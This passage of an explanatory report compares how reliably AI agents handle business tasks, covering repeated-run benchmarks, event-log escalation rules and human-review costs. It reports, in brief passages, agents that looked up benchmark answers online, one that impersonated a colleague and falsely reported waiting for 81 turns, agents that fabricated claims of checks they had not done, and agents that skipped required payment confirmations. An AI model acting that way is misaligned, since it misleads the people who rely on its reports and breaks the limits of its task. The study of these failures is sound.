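with the average taken over groups of tasks with similar confidence. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A third measure, the Brier score, combines the two by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and subtracting the result from 1.

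An agent that reports 90% confidence for every refund and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the shop choose which refunds to review. An agent that reports 60% for every correct refund and 50% for every wrong one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, because the shop could find all the errors by reviewing every refund below 55%. Discrimination is more useful for choosing which refunds to review, while calibration helps when the shop needs an error probability to compare with the cost of a check.

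The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic actions.

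### Results for 15 models

The Princeton team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which agents search the web, read files and run code to answer questions, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

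The researchers ran each agent on every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so the remaining differences between runs came from other sources, such as tiny variations in the computation. They also tested five rewordings of each instruction, some with typos and abbreviations, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault.

Success rates rose steadily from the oldest models to the newest, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved and violations became rarer, while outcome consistency changed little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order.

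Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a discrimination score of 0.567, barely better than chance. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.720 for the later model, and calibration rose from 0.728 to 0.890. A shop could use GPT-5.5's confidence to help select refunds for review, but it would still miss many errors that the agent made confidently.

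In Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, most agents handled injected faults well, and several kept their full success rate. Rewording the instructions caused larger drops, cutting some agents' success rates by more than a tenth and one agent's by 30%. Customers phrase the same request in many ways, so a company that tests only one clear wording of each request will probably overestimate its agent's success rate.

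On τ-bench, the researchers looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and agents that gave in to pressure to break the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. This is a concern for shops that want to automate refunds, though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

Measured reliability barely improved, partly because of how the overall score is calculated. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and even weak models were already so robust that they had little room to improve on that measure. An agent that goes from failing every time to succeeding half the time also becomes less consistent, even though it is more useful. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 overall despite failing about four-fifths of its attempts and breaking a rule in 64% of tasks. The overall score is therefore a poor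 basis for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the measures separately and setting minimum results before testing. This seems sensible, because a company that sets the minimums afterwards may be tempted to pick ones its agent has already met.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each, so the same models might behave differently in a company's own system. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task can change the success rate by almost four percentage points. Some agents had looked up GAIA's answers online, but the team blocked this for the final version.

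### Repeated tests of newer models

In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still covered the same 15 agents, but other researchers have tested newer models repeatedly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business workflows, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, 20 times each. An AI model played the customer, and software checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records and no others. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran auditing tasks eight times each. The table shows the average success rate for one run and the share of tasks an agent would pass every time.

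| Test | Model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points on one run and by 30 points over 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of the workflows every time and succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the others. A company that could identify in advance the workflows the agent always passes might let it handle similar cases alone and give the rest to employees.

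Gemini 3.8 Flash passed far fewer auditing tasks than GPT-6 Astra on a single run, but it had more tasks that it passed on all eight runs. GPT-6 Astra would still make fewer errors if each agent did all the work. Gemini would be the better choice only if a company could limit it to the tasks it always passes. Neither agent is close to handling this work unsupervised.

Failures in these tests can be hard to see. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A company therefore can't measure success by counting runs that finish without an error message.

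The leading models look more reliable in some tests. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks that required them to work with other software, running each task five times. Each model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share passed in all five runs ranged from 42% to 86%. The strongest models' pass rates fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points between a single run and a requirement to pass all five, while the small GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 26. Errors over successive steps also did not multiply as independent errors would.

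The same model can also be consistent at one kind of work and erratic at another. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about data, GPT-6 Astra's results on yes-or-no tasks barely changed over ten runs, but its success rate on the auditing tasks fell from 44% to 13% over eight runs. A company can't assume that an agent that is consistent in one department will be consistent in another.

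Average scores can hide this instability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 12 of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once in five runs succeeded all five times. The average score hardly differed between the repeated runs and the originally recorded ones, because lucky and unlucky results cancelled out.

### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will remove the need for separate reliability measures only if they reach perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report complete confidence. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can differ in important ways, as the two refund agents do. The researchers also expect test designers to keep writing harder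 tasks as models improve.

Newer results suggest that the objection is right for some work. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one run and 97.5% on all four, so repeating the test revealed almost no inconsistency. The questions were probably easy for the model, which used an average of only 204 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of reasoning per answer. On a stricter measure that counts families of questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%.

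Repeated tests can still be useful at such high success rates. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day with a 97.8% success rate would make 22 mistakes a day. If it gave the same answers every time, the mistakes would probably come from a few kinds of request, and the shop could identify those requests and send them to an employee. The researchers' reply is much stronger for harder work such as auditing, because even the best models in the table pass many tasks only some of the time.

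### Where errors enter long tasks

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but not where it first goes wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were research questions that took many steps to answer.

The paper illustrates the problem with a run from another test, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

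In the 95 runs, errors usually began early. In the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was another 67% of the run. Early bookkeeping mistakes in AccountingBench carried forward similarly. About 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have checked something it had not.

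In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In the refund example, the agent might first assume that the customer had returned both the coat and the boots. If it then ignored a warehouse record that listed only the coat, it would still propose a £200 refund.

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected and corrected each error. An independent checker that read the evidence the agent had ignored would have worked for 74% of the errors. Setting the task's goal and limits in writing beforehand would have worked for 67%, and checking the agent's beliefs against the actual system before it acted would have worked for 43%. Human review would have worked for 33% and was never the most direct remedy. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the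 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

These percentages are judgements about what would have happened with the controls in place, since nobody repeated the runs to find out. Claude, an AI model, made the judgements from written instructions, and the researchers have not measured how well its judgements agree with people's. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of that mistake. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the decisive mistake can come after the first one.

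The study also included only failed runs. Runs in which an agent corrected its mistake would usually have succeeded and been left out, so it is unsurprising that no agent's response in the sample fully removed the original error. The results can help in deciding where to look for errors, but they can't show how often agents recover from them. They also provide little evidence about payments, because almost none of the runs touched a system outside the test.

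Some of the failures came mainly from software outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that had not come from any agent. A company should count such crashes separately in its own tests, because a more accurate model may not prevent them, but a simple rule can reject any answer produced after one.

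## Estimating errors and review costs from a company's event log

Repeated tests require an agent and a set of tasks with known answers. A company still deciding whether to use an agent may have neither, but it often has years of records of how its employees and software did the work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, March 2026) uses such records to estimate which steps an agent could take alone, how often it would go wrong and how many steps would be left for people. The paper cites industry examples such as the McDonald's trial as motivation, but its results come from one company's purchasing records.

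### What an event log contains

An event log is a table in which each row records one thing that happened in one case, with the time and usually the person or program responsible. Pal and Bhattacharya used *BPI Challenge 2019*, a public log from a multinational paint and coatings company that operates from the Netherlands. A case in this log is one line of a purchase order, such as 40 drums of solvent. An invented case might look like this:

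| Case | Activity | Date | User | Order value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4501-10 | Create purchase order item | 5 March | Employee 14 | €2,000 |
| 4501-10 | Record goods receipt | 19 March | Employee 201 | €2,000 |
| 4501-10 | Record invoice receipt | 22 March | Employee 77 | €2,000 |
| 4501-10 | Clear invoice | 5 April | Program 3 | €2,000 |

The real log has 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events of 42 kinds. Its users are 607 people and 20 automated programs, so the company had already automated part of the work. Many cases are more complicated than the solvent order. A line for a year's rent has 12 receipts, each with its own invoice, and a line for logistics services can have hundreds of receipts.

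### States, next actions and missing examples

Pal and Bhattacharya treat each point between two events as a decision about what to do next. The information available at that point is the state. In the simplest version, the state is just the last activity, which gives 42 states. After "record goods receipt", for example, the next action might be "record invoice receipt", and the two form a state-action pair. The log shows how often each pair occurred.

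The last activity alone leaves out facts that could change the decision, such as whether the order is worth €200 or €200,000. Pal and Bhattacharya therefore added the type of item, whether the invoice has to wait for the goods, the value band of the order, and whether a person or a program acted. This produced 668 states. But the same events are spread over many more pairs, so each pair has fewer past examples.

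| Information in the state | States | State-action pairs | Decisions in pairs seen under 200 times | Decisions in pairs seen under 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last activity | 42 | 498 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Also item type and invoice rule | 190 | 1,217 | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Also value and person or program | 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

With the most detailed states, 12.5% of decisions belong to pairs with fewer than 1,000 examples, even in a log of 1.6 million events. The share falls to 1.7% with a threshold of 50, and the data give no particular reason to choose 1,000. The share also depends on the size of the log. If a smaller company had the same pattern of purchases but a tenth as many, about 12.5% of its decisions would belong to pairs with fewer than 100 examples.

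*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the same idea to other machine-learning systems. It also uses Good-Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, to estimate how often situations that are absent from the data will occur. The method divides the number of situations seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a log of 10,000 decisions has 50 that are each the only example of their kind, about 0.5% of future decisions will probably be of a kind that the log doesn't contain.

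Their formula for overall accuracy shows why such gaps matter:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered decisions + B × accuracy on the rest,

where B is the share of decisions with too few examples. If B is 12.5% and an agent is right 95% of the time on well-covered decisions but only 60% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 91%. Even a perfect record on the well-covered decisions would raise this only to 95%.

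### When a person takes over

Under Pal and Bhattacharya's escalation rule, a person takes the next step if the log has too few examples of the current state, if the steps that followed that state in the past varied too much, or if too much money is at stake. In their main tests, the minimum is 50 examples.

They measure variety with entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of past cases in which each action came next. If the same action always followed, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally common actions give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. If one action followed 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because the next step is fairly easy to guess.

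Pal and Bhattacharya use a risk score in place of the monetary cost of an error. The score is built from fields available in the log and reflects the order's value and whether the activity is on a list of 18 that often signal an exception, such as changing a price or removing a block on a payment. A person takes over when the score exceeds 0.6. Pal and Bhattacharya advise companies to use their own estimates of what errors cost.

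The states with the most varied next steps mostly involve people handling exceptions. For example, after a change of approval on a high-value standard order that does not have to wait for a goods receipt, the entropy of the next step is 3.07 bits, about the same as if eight next steps were equally common. It seems sensible to keep people in charge of these states.

But entropy measures how much the next event varies, not how hard the work is. If half of a company's suppliers send the invoice before the goods and half send it afterwards, the next event is hard to predict, but an employee can easily record whichever arrives. The log also includes events that aren't the company's own actions, such as "vendor creates invoice". An agent doesn't have to decide whether a supplier sends an invoice, so part of the measured variety is unrelated to the agent's work.

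### Why 72% of steps is only half of the cases

With an entropy limit of 2.0 bits, 72.2% of the steps in the full log don't need a person, but only 49.6% of the cases can run from start to finish without one. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the shares are 53.3% and 7.1%.

The gap arises because a single difficult step brings a person into a case. The average case has between five and six decisions. If each of 5.5 steps independently had a 72.2% chance of not requiring a person, only about 17% of cases would run without one (0.722^5.5 ≈ 0.17). The real share is higher because difficult steps tend to occur in the same cases, and because short cases have fewer steps that might require a person.

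A few very common states explain most of the jump from 7.1% to 49.6%. In the later cases that Pal and Bhattacharya set aside for testing, 33 states fell between the two limits. They accounted for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. Most involved creating an order line, recording goods or recording an invoice. A company that wants its employees to touch fewer cases should therefore examine such states first, since making an agent reliable in a rare state would free very few cases.

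### The test on later cases

To check their estimates, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and ran it on the remaining 20%. In each state, the agent chose the most common past action. They counted a case as safely completed if every action the agent chose on its own matched the next action in the log. They automatically counted steps that went to a person as correct.

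| Entropy limit | Agent's steps that matched the log | Safe completion, predicted | Safe completion, observed | Cases with no person and no mismatch | Human steps per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

The estimates for single steps were close: the share of steps that matched differed from the share predicted from earlier cases by 3.4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that the company's habits were stable over the period. A company should check for this stability before relying on an old log.

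The simulated agent was too inaccurate to use. With the entropy limit at 2.0 bits, 42.3% of the test cases needed no person, but the agent matched the log throughout in only 16.1% of all test cases, so it went wrong in more than three-fifths of the cases it handled alone. These errors are partly due to the limit. A state with four equally common next actions has an entropy of exactly 2 bits and passes the test, although an agent that always picks the same action there would match the log only a quarter of the time.

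### Why multiplying step probabilities was too pessimistic

The predictions for whole cases were too low at all three limits in the table, by up to ten percentage points. Pal and Bhattacharya multiplied the probabilities of matching at each step, which assumes that a match at one step doesn't change the probability of a match at the next. But in the log, a case that had followed the usual route so far was likely to continue on it.

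Suppose, for example, that half of a company's orders are routine and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, while the other half are unusual and it gets each step right 60% of the time. The average accuracy is 79.5% per step, and compounding that over five steps gives a completion rate of 32%. But the agent actually completes about 95% of the routine orders and 8% of the unusual ones, or 51% overall, because the errors are concentrated in orders that would have failed anyway.

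Tests of real agents have found the same pattern. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested two models on household tasks in a simulated environment and found that multiplication understated their reliability at every length beyond a few steps. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, models completed chains of 20 linked software tasks 33 percentage points more often than their results on the separate tasks predicted. GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of the chains, compared with a predicted 35%. Grading may explain part of this gap, because many of the failures occurred in the final answer, which was required for every separate task but only once per chain.

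*Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead reports that reliability falls faster than independent errors would imply as tasks get longer. The paper attributes this to correlated errors across steps. But correlation alone would normally make reliability fall more slowly, as in the example of the two kinds of order. A more likely explanation is that individual steps become harder in longer tasks, for instance because an agent may lose track of an early instruction. Wang and colleagues treat the product of step probabilities only as a baseline, because recovery from errors and links between steps can push the true success rate above or below it. A company should therefore measure, where possible, how many whole cases succeed, and treat the product as a rough guess.

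### The cost of a stricter rule

Pal and Bhattacharya calculate the cost of oversight by adding up, for every state, how often a case passes through it and what a step there costs. If all agent steps cost the same and all human steps cost the same, this simplifies to

cost per case = agent steps × cost of an agent step + human steps × cost of a human step.

Suppose an agent step costs $0.10, a human step costs $5, and a case has 5.5 decisions. Under the strict rule (1.5 bits), people take 3.02 steps and the agent takes the other 2.48, so a case costs 3.02 × $5 + 2.48 × $0.10, or about $15.35. Under the loose rule (2.25 bits), people take 1.90 steps and a case costs about $9.86. Human work makes up nearly all of the cost under both rules, so a cheaper agent would save little.

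The strict rule costs about $5.49 more per case than the loose rule and raises safe completion from 45.2% to 55.6%, preventing 10.4 failures per 100 cases. Each prevented failure therefore costs about $53 ($5.49 / 0.104), so the strict rule is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than that. The strict rule is better if a failure means paying a €2,000 invoice twice, but not if an employee can correct the entry in five minutes.

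But the company could also have people take every step. The table shows the total cost per case, including failures, for this option and for the rule with the limit at 2.0 bits, at three possible costs of a failed case.

| Rule | Cost of steps | Failed cases | Total if a failure costs $20 | $40 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (2.25 bits) | $9.86 | 54.8% | $20.82 | $31.78 | $64.66 |
| Middle (2.0 bits) | $11.62 | 50.4% | $21.70 | $31.78 | $62.02 |
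| Strict (1.5 bits) | $15.35 | 44.4% | $24.23 | $33.11 | $59.75 |
| People take every step | $27.50 | 0% by assumption | $27.50 | $27.50 | $27.50 |

At these prices, the strict rule is never the cheapest choice. The loose rule is cheapest if a failure costs less than about $32, and above that the company would spend less without the agent. The two rules break even at $53 per failure, but a manager who compared only those two options could end up paying for both a bad agent and a lot of human work.

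These totals favour people because the method assumes that they never make mistakes. If they got each step right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, safe completion under the strict rule would fall from 55.6% to about 48%. The strict rule would then beat the loose one only if a failure cost more than about $83, rather than $53. If people took every step, they would complete only about 75% of cases correctly, and this would beat the loose rule if a failure cost more than about $51. A company should use measured error rates for its employees, since the experiments on doctors and programmers give little reason to assume perfection.

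### Why matching the log does not mean being right

The test treats the next action in the log as the correct one, but the log also records employees' mistakes. Porter, Masse and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, checked the same log against the company's rules for matching orders, goods and invoices. They judged only 43.7% of completed service purchases compliant, compared with 96.8% of the largest group of purchases. Some of the mismatched amounts may be harmless, since taxes, delivery charges and changes made to disguise the company's data could have altered them. But the test would still score an agent as correct if it copied a real violation.

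An agent would also fail the test whenever it sensibly left out an unnecessary step that appears in the log. In the largest group of purchases, nobody needs to remove a payment block if the goods arrive before the invoice, but Porter and colleagues found this extra step in 21% of such cases. Those cases took a median of 91 days from order to payment, compared with 72.

Some problems do not appear in the sequence of actions. In 3,384 completed cases, the same employee created the order line and recorded the receipt of the goods, which weakens the separation of duties that auditors look for. These were 1.7% of cases but 8.6% of the total value of completed cases. The states in *The Stochastic Gap* show whether a person or a program acted, but not which person or program. An agent that did both jobs could therefore match every action in the log and still weaken the company's controls.

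Many cases were also unfinished when the log ended. After removing cases with implausible dates, Porter and colleagues counted 54,582 unfinished cases out of 251,463, or 21.7%. The most recent cases had the least time to finish, so the 20% that Pal and Bhattacharya used for testing probably contains a higher proportion of unfinished cases. The agent has fewer chances to make an error in a case that stops early, which could make safe completion look better than it would be for finished orders.

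The log also contains no results for actions that nobody took. If employees always held invoices above €50,000 for a second check, the log cannot show what would have happened without that check. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, describe event logs as partial records shaped by a company's policies and incentives, and argue that predicting the next event does not by itself justify taking an action. They want tests that also credit an agent for asking, waiting or refusing. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that their test measures imitation and cannot replace a test of a working agent.

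### What a log can tell a company about a modern agent

The simulated agent is a counting rule, not a language model, and it reads no invoices or emails. In *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, Weytjens and Weber (2026) tested a similar rule against several kinds of neural network, including language models, on seven event logs. Their rule predicted the activity that most often followed the last one. The language models clearly beat it on only two logs, neither of them the paint company's. On the paint company's log, the models learned the common activities and largely ignored the rare ones.

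This suggests that a company with only activity codes will gain little from a more sophisticated predictor. It is much weaker evidence about modern agents, because the largest model tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and received the codes without any documents. An agent that can read in a supplier's email that half the drums were damaged has information that the log lacks.

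The entropy limits may also be too pessimistic for an agent that remembers the whole case. Pal and Bhattacharya's states leave out everything before the last activity. After an invoice arrives, for example, the right next step depends on whether the goods came earlier. When Weytjens and Weber used the full sequence of activities in the paint company's log, the average entropy was only 0.75 bits. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two analyses used differently prepared data and a sequence that occurs only once automatically scores zero. But they suggest that some steps look unpredictable only because the state omits relevant history. Pal and Bhattacharya note that adding more detail leaves fewer examples of each state.

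For a company considering a modern agent, the log is therefore most useful for describing the work. It shows how many cases of each kind arrive, which states most cases pass through, where employees handle exceptions, and how much money is involved. The company can use this to choose what to test and to estimate how many steps a given rule would send to people. If it expects 250,000 cases a year and a rule sends 2.26 steps per case to people, they will have to take about 565,000 steps a year. That estimate doesn't depend on how good the agent is, since the rule uses only the log.

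The 55.6% and 45.2% measure how well a counting rule copies one company's past, not how often an agent would make errors. A modern agent could do much better than the rule or fail in ways that employees never did. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested 18 models on simulated payments and found that ten of them sometimes skipped a required confirmation step, in up to about 5% of checkouts, although they almost always completed the payment. A company cannot learn from a log of past human work how often a new agent will skip such a step, so it has to run the agent on cases kept out of its development, as *READY or Not* (2026) does.

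## Testing an agent and its reviewer together

Testing an agent alone does not show how well it would work with a person checking some of its cases. In September 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, published a method for estimating this, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). *READY or Not* applies the method to 16 agents and 750 medical cases. Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of human review to reach the same target. No one reviewed the agents' work in this test. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend heavily on that figure.

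### Choosing and testing a review rule

The company starts with cases whose correct outcomes it knows. It runs the agent on each case and records the agent's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

The company then uses some of the cases to choose a review rule. Under the simplest rule, it accepts every answer with a stated confidence at or above a threshold, and an employee reviews the rest. A higher threshold means more review and, if the agent's more confident answers are more often correct, fewer errors in the unreviewed work. The company compares thresholds and picks the cheapest one that meets its target, such as 95% of cases completed correctly. The agent doesn't have to run again for each threshold, because the rule applies after it has finished its work.

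Next, the company freezes the rule and applies it to the remaining cases, because the threshold that performs best on one set of cases usually does so partly by luck. If the rule misses the target on the remaining cases, the company must test any adjusted rule on fresh ones, since it would otherwise be fitting the rule to the test.

A company can use saved results to compare review rules only when the person reviews finished work. If an agent asks for approval halfway through a task, the reviewer's answer changes what the agent does next, so the company has to run or simulate the agent and the reviewer together under each rule.

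### The formulas for reliability and cost

The reliability of the agent and the reviewer together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose the online shop accepts 80% of its agent's refunds without review, 95% of those are correct, and employees get 90% of the others right. The combined reliability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 94%.

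The cost is

cost per case = cost of running the agent + (1 − c) × cost of a review.

This formula leaves out the cost of errors. The company has to consider that cost when it sets the target, because the method finds the cheapest way to reach a target but does not show whether the target is worth reaching.

### The clinical-audit test

The 750 cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built from the anonymised records of one US medical centre. In each case, the agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", one for missing data and one for an ambiguous medical picture. It also states its confidence as a percentage.

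The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. They used the first half to choose each agent's threshold and the second to test it. For a target of 76%, they chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half, to allow for luck. Across all agents and targets, 95% of the thresholds passed the test on the second half with this five-point margin, and only 46% passed without it.

A rule passed only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability in the second half was at least 76%. This bound is a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true reliability in no more than 5% of such tests. The table shows four of the agents. The accuracy of accepted work follows from the reliability formula. For Sonnet 5, it is (0.856 − 0.296 × 0.9) / 0.704 ≈ 84%.

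| Agent | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases reviewed, second half | Accuracy of accepted work | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 75% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | none accepted | 90.0% | 90.0% |

### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

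Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review, mainly because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (a discrimination score of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5).

For every 1,000 cases, people would review 296 of Sonnet 5's answers and 392 of GPT-5.4's. If a review costs $50, the extra 96 reviews for GPT-5.4 would cost $4,800. Chatrath and colleagues report that Sonnet 5 itself costs more, averaging $0.92 per case compared with $0.73 for GPT-5.4, but this reduces its advantage by only $190 per 1,000 cases.

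The $4,800 may be too low, because Sonnet 5 also ended up more reliable. To reach an estimated 80% on the second half, Sonnet 5 would have needed review on 12.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 29.3%, a difference of $8,650 per 1,000 cases. But the researchers could identify those thresholds only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on the frozen rules.

The two agents were also less evenly matched than the headline figures suggest. A breakdown by type of answer implies that overall accuracy in the second half was about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4. The thresholds came from the first half, where the agents were level, so better-informed confidence probably explains most of the difference in how much review they needed. It does not explain the six-point gap in the accuracy of accepted work, because Sonnet 5 was already about six points more accurate across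 the second half.

### Why GLM-5.2 failed and Gemini-3.1-Pro passed

GLM-5.2 had the least review of any agent. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound, 72.5%, was below it. Better reviewers could not have changed this result, because they would have seen only 41 of the 375 cases. Even if they had got all 41 right, the bound would have risen to only about 74%.

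GLM-5.2's 75.7% accuracy on the first half seems to have been high by chance. Accuracy fell to about 71.5% on the second half, so a threshold that had looked safe let through too many errors. The agent is still usable with a stricter rule. The rule chosen for an 80% target sent 37.6% of the agent's cases to review and passed, with a lower bound of 81.6%.

Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and often reported 100%, so there were few possible thresholds. None reached 81% on the first half, which left reviewing every case as the only rule. Its 90% reliability is therefore just the assumed success rate of the reviewers. A company using this rule would pay for the agent and still have a person check every case.

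This result partly reflects how the researchers set the rule. The looser rule chosen for a 71% target reviewed a third of Gemini's cases, and its lower bound on the second half was 80.8%, well above 76%. A company could also review somewhere between a third and all of the cases by randomly selecting a share of those tied at the same confidence. Ties affected other agents too. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's next available threshold went far beyond the target.

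### Why the limit was 90%

The combined reliability is a weighted average of the accuracy of work accepted without review and the reviewers' success rate, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. The researchers assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time, and no agent's accepted work reached 90% accuracy at any threshold they examined, so no rule could raise the combined reliability above 90%. If a better agent handled half the cases unreviewed at 95% accuracy, the combined reliability would reach 92.5%.

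For a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of its cases. In *Introducing READY*, the company's announcement, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu attribute this to the reviewers' own accuracy, but the five-point margin is just as important. The margin raises the target to 90% on the first half, which only full review can reach. Without the margin, 15 of the 16 agents could reach an estimated 85% on the second half with between 30% and 85% of cases reviewed, though again the researchers could pick those thresholds only in hindsight. A company with a high target would do better to test more cases and use a smaller margin than to conclude that it must review everything.

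### If reviewers are right less often

The researchers repeated the calculation with other reviewer success rates. The table shows the results for the two agents at the 76% target, with the difference in cost at $50 a review.

| Reviewers right | Sonnet 5, cases reviewed | GPT-5.4, cases reviewed | Extra cost of GPT-5.4 per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | $13,600 |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | $10,150 |
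| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | $4,800 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | $1,850 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | $800 |

Sonnet 5's advantage nearly disappears if reviewers are perfect and almost triples if they are right only 80% of the time. At 80%, nine of the 16 agents could qualify only by sending every case to a person. A company that doesn't know how accurate its reviewers are therefore can't say how much the choice of agent is worth.

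The agent had already correctly answered about 55% of the cases that Sonnet 5's rule passed to reviewers. To reach the assumed 90%, the reviewers would have to leave all the correct answers alone and fix about 78% of the wrong ones (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.78 ≈ 0.90). The doctors and the testers of a coding agent in the experiments described earlier fell short of this.

Sonnet 5's rule would still have passed with much worse reviewers, as long as they were right 68% of the time, which means fixing about three errors in ten. GPT-5.4's rule needed reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time, which means fixing more than half of the errors. These minimums are perhaps the method's most useful output, because a company can compare them with its own reviewers' results.

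Chatrath and colleagues provide a little evidence on how often clinicians agree about such cases. Two clinicians independently judged 25 of them and agreed on 80%. Both could have been right 90% of the time, but only if they were never wrong about the same case. The clinicians worked from three AI reports rather than one agent's answer, and the 25 cases were not ones that an agent had marked as doubtful. Cases that an agent marks as doubtful may be harder for people too.

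A study of manageable size could have measured reviewers directly. Sonnet 5's rule sent 111 of the 375 test cases to review, which would cost $5,550 at $50 each. The company could then count how many cases ended up right instead of assuming a value for h. It could also time the reviews, since the cost formula uses the same amount for every review but doubtful cases may take longer than average.

### What counted as a correct answer

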